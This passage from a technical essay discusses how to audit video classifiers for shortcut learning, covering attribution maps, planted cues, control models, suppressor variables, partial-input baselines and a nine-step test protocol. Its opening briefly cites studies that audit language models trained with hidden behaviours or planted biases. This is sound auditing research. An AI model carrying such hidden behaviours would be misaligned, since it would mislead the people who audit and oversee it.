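A hit rate can depend on how the experimenters made their control models. The clearest warnings about this come from research on language models. *AuditBench* (2026) tests auditing tools on 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, and warns that a benchmark whose models were all trained the same way risks creating false confidence in tools that fail on harder targets.

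*How to train your model organism* (2026) planted demographic biases in clinical language models and tested whether an automated auditor could find them. The auditor recovered racial bias most often, then gender bias, then age bias. Results also varied with the models' other qualities. Among models with a gender bias, one tool uncovered less about the bias in those that kept more of their original conversational ability (a correlation of −0.40). Among models with a racial bias, the more accurate ones revealed more (0.49). A control that barely works outside its planted behaviour may therefore give a misleading hit rate.

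Researchers often plant a behaviour in a model by fine-tuning it narrowly on that behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that results can vary a lot with the training method, and that it is unclear whether they carry over to behaviours that arise naturally.

For video, the best available approach is to train control networks with the same architecture and pretraining as the audited network on the whole benchmark with the cue added, and to repeat this with different random starting weights. A network that learns a planted square alongside 400 ordinary classes is a closer match to the audited network than one that learns ten actions with a square in every clip.

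The number of models also matters more than the number of clips. In Liu and Yang's trial, the three runs on each flawed model always agreed, so Liu and Yang treated the 72 runs as only 24 independent observations. Similarly, a thousand maps from one control network are evidence about only that network. Even if a method raises no alarm on ten negative controls, its false-alarm rate could be as high as 26%, since a method with that rate would pass all ten about 5% of the time. Ruling out a rate above 5% with the same confidence takes 59 controls with no alarms.

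### A marked cue may not be a shortcut

Even if the resemblance holds and the map correctly marks a region the model uses, that region may contain both true and spurious cues. When a map marks a tennis racket, the network could be recognising the swing, which is part of playing tennis, or just the racket, which would also lead it to label someone restringing a racket as playing. Planted squares avoid this ambiguity because they contain no part of the action.

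Editing one property of the region at a time addresses this objection. Freezing the clips, for example, removes the movement but keeps the foreground's appearance.

A model can also use a region that is unrelated to the label. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a minimal example. Let s be the signal to recover and d a disturbance, and suppose the model receives

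x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d

The difference x₁ − x₂ equals s, so a perfect model gives x₂ a weight of −1, although x₂ alone carries no information about s. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor.

A panning camera could create a suppressor in video. If an arm moves 3 pixels per frame and the camera adds 2, the arm appears to move 5 pixels and the background 2. A network that subtracts the background's movement from the arm's gets the correct answer, 3. The gradient has the same size for both inputs, so a map of absolute gradients marks the background as strongly as the arm. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) reports that several popular methods, including gradient methods and relevance propagation, give importance to suppressors. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) reports that such methods don't distinguish a suppressor from a confounder, which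 in this setting is a variable associated with the label.

Editing the clip also doesn't show whether the background is a spurious cue. Freezing the background changes the network's answer from 3 to 5, which shows that the network uses it, but one still has to check whether the background's movement predicts the label in the data. If it doesn't, the network is using the background to correct for the camera's movement.

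Even a real shortcut can be harmless. A broadcaster that only classifies professional matches loses little if its network relies on the court. The size of the harm has to be measured separately, as *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing* (2022) found with medical images. It compared models whose internal features predicted patients' ages about equally well, with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years. Performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age for models trained on balanced data and 47% for models trained on biased data. The study measured encoding, but attribution doesn't show the size of the harm either.

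### Do more plausible maps go with less shortcut use?

If attribution maps were a good guide to shortcuts, training a network until its maps look right should also stop it from using the wrong cues. Dembinsky and colleagues tested this in November 2026 on the clothing images described earlier, with their coloured squares, matching backgrounds and tints. They used explanation-guided learning, which adds a second term to the ordinary training loss:

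L = L_classification + λ L_guidance

Here λ sets the weight of the guidance. They compared four versions of the guidance term, each based on a mask that outlines the item of clothing. Two act on the attribution map:

- Invariance penalises attribution outside the mask.
- Alignment rewards the map for resembling the mask.

The others change the images that the network trains on:

- Sufficiency trains the network to classify the clothing with everything else removed.
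- Uncertainty trains it to spread its prediction evenly over the classes when the clothing is missing.

Penalising or aligning the maps raised the share of attribution on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy on images with randomly assigned cues by at most 1.6 points on average. Training on the clothing alone improved the maps less but raised this accuracy by up to 4.8 points. It also shifted the network's reliance towards the clothing the most, measured as accuracy on clothing without a cue minus accuracy on a cue without clothing.

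The comparison favored the map-based objectives in one respect, because Dembinsky and colleagues chose the λ for each objective that gave the highest accuracy with random cues. But the averages include weak shortcuts, which left little to correct.

A network can learn to produce a clean map while still using the shortcut. During training, the guidance used the plain gradient, which can saturate. If a network's score jumps when the square's colour crosses some threshold but is flat on either side, the gradient on the square is zero for almost every image, even though changing the square from red to blue still changes the prediction. Dembinsky and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it fits their finding that the improvement carried over well to other gradient-based maps and less consistently to occlusion, LIME and SHAP.

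The type of shortcut also limits what a plausible map can show. Removing everything outside the clothing eliminates a corner square, and training on the resulting images worked best for squares and strong background cues. It worked less well for the tint, which also covers the clothing. A network that relies on the tint can therefore have a map that falls entirely on the clothing.

Attributions can become less faithful even as a network becomes more robust. When the background matched the label in 95% of training images, training on the clothing alone improved accuracy with random cues and made the network rely more on the clothing. But all six attribution methods became less faithful, meaning that their rankings were worse at predicting the effect of removing parts of the image.

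These results show that a plausible map does not prove a network has stopped using a shortcut, at least when the training rewarded plausible maps. They are weaker evidence about ordinary networks, whose training does not reward such maps. They also come from small synthetic images, and the relationship between maps and shortcut use might differ for natural cues in video.

### One prediction, one model, one benchmark

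A claim about shortcut learning can concern one prediction ("the court made the network label this clip as tennis"), a model ("the network relies on courts") or a benchmark ("relying on courts raises scores on Kinetics"). *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar distinction for text classifiers, between a spurious correlation in a dataset, a model that exploits it, and a prediction that depends on it.

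One of their experiments shows that a model can use a cue that doesn't decide most of its individual predictions. They trained a network to judge whether film reviews were positive, and tested it on 100 reviews that contained a numerical rating such as 8/10. Inverting the rating changed 34% of the predictions, so the network did use ratings, but deleting the rating changed only 9%. Integrated gradients placed a number from 1 to 10 among the five most important words in 78% of the reviews, even though inverting the rating left most predictions unchanged, so a marked cue can contribute to a prediction without deciding it.

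Showing that a classifier relied on a shortcut for one prediction requires editing that clip. This is easier to show when the shortcut and the other evidence in the clip point to different labels. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026), a study of classifiers for images with text, evaluates shortcut detection only on inputs where the prediction followed a planted shortcut despite contradictory evidence. The video equivalent would be a clip of a golf swing on a baseball field that the network labels as baseball.

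To generalize from one clip to the model, an auditor needs many clips, chosen without looking at their maps, and an estimate of how often and how strongly the cue affects the output. Maps can contribute when aggregated, as when Achara and colleagues compared region rankings across a dataset with those of a balanced model. Background swaps provide more direct evidence. They also show that reliance can differ greatly between scenes, so the auditor should state which classes the claim covers.

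A claim about the benchmark requires evidence that the cue predicts the label. This evidence usually comes from a classifier that receives only the cue. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) points out, for text, that such a classifier is a different model from one that receives the whole input, so its success doesn't show that the whole-input model takes the shortcut.

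In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this on SNLI, a dataset where the task is to decide whether the second sentence of a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A model given only the second sentence was right 70% of the time, so the benchmark permits a shortcut. Accuracy rose to 91% for a model given both sentences.

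Srikanth and Rudinger then picked 300 pairs that simple models had mostly solved by such shortcuts, and rewrote the first sentence so that the correct label changed. A model that ignored the first sentence would have kept its old answer. The full model gave the new correct answer about 73% of the time on average, but only 42% of the time when the label changed from "neither" to "follows". It had learned to use the first sentence, but not equally well for every kind of change. They call a high score from partial input an "agnostic warning sign" because the full model might be ignoring the rest of the input, and only a further test can show whether it is.

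A low score from partial input isn't conclusive either. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) shows that a simple pattern can be invisible in either part of the input alone. Suppose that in a video benchmark, players in red serve on clay courts and smash on grass, while players in blue do the opposite. Neither the shirt nor the court predicts the action by itself, but together they determine it. A classifier that received only the background would score no better than chance, and someone might wrongly conclude that the benchmark has no such shortcut.

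### A test protocol

An audit of a video classifier could proceed in this order:

1. Write down the suspected cue, the class it should favour and whether the claim concerns a prediction, a model or a benchmark. Fix the score and threshold that will count as an alarm.
2. Train a classifier on the cue alone to check whether it predicts the label. If it doesn't, consider whether the cue could be a suppressor or matter only in combination with another cue.
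3. Plant similar cues in the benchmark's own clips. Match the suspected cue's size, duration and visibility, and use several match rates.
4. Train control models with the audited model's architecture and pretraining, including some that rely on the cue only partly. Use conflict tests and changes in logits to establish how much each one relies on it, without consulting any maps.
5. Give the maps to someone who doesn't know which models use the cue. Choose the attribution method on half of the control models, then measure its hit and false-alarm rates on the other half.
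6. Apply the method to the audited model, using clips that contain the cue and attributions for the class it should favour. Calculate the new probability with the hit rate for cues of similar strength.
7. Edit the cue in a random sample of real clips, even if the maps were silent. Compare the effect with an edit of the same size elsewhere in the frame. Repeat the test with the true cue obscured, in case the suspected cue is a backup.
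8. Measure accuracy on clips from the intended use in which the cue and the label disagree, to find out how much harm the shortcut does.
9. Report the result for the claim in step 1 and no broader one. If the method stayed silent, list the kinds and strengths of cue that it detected in the control models.
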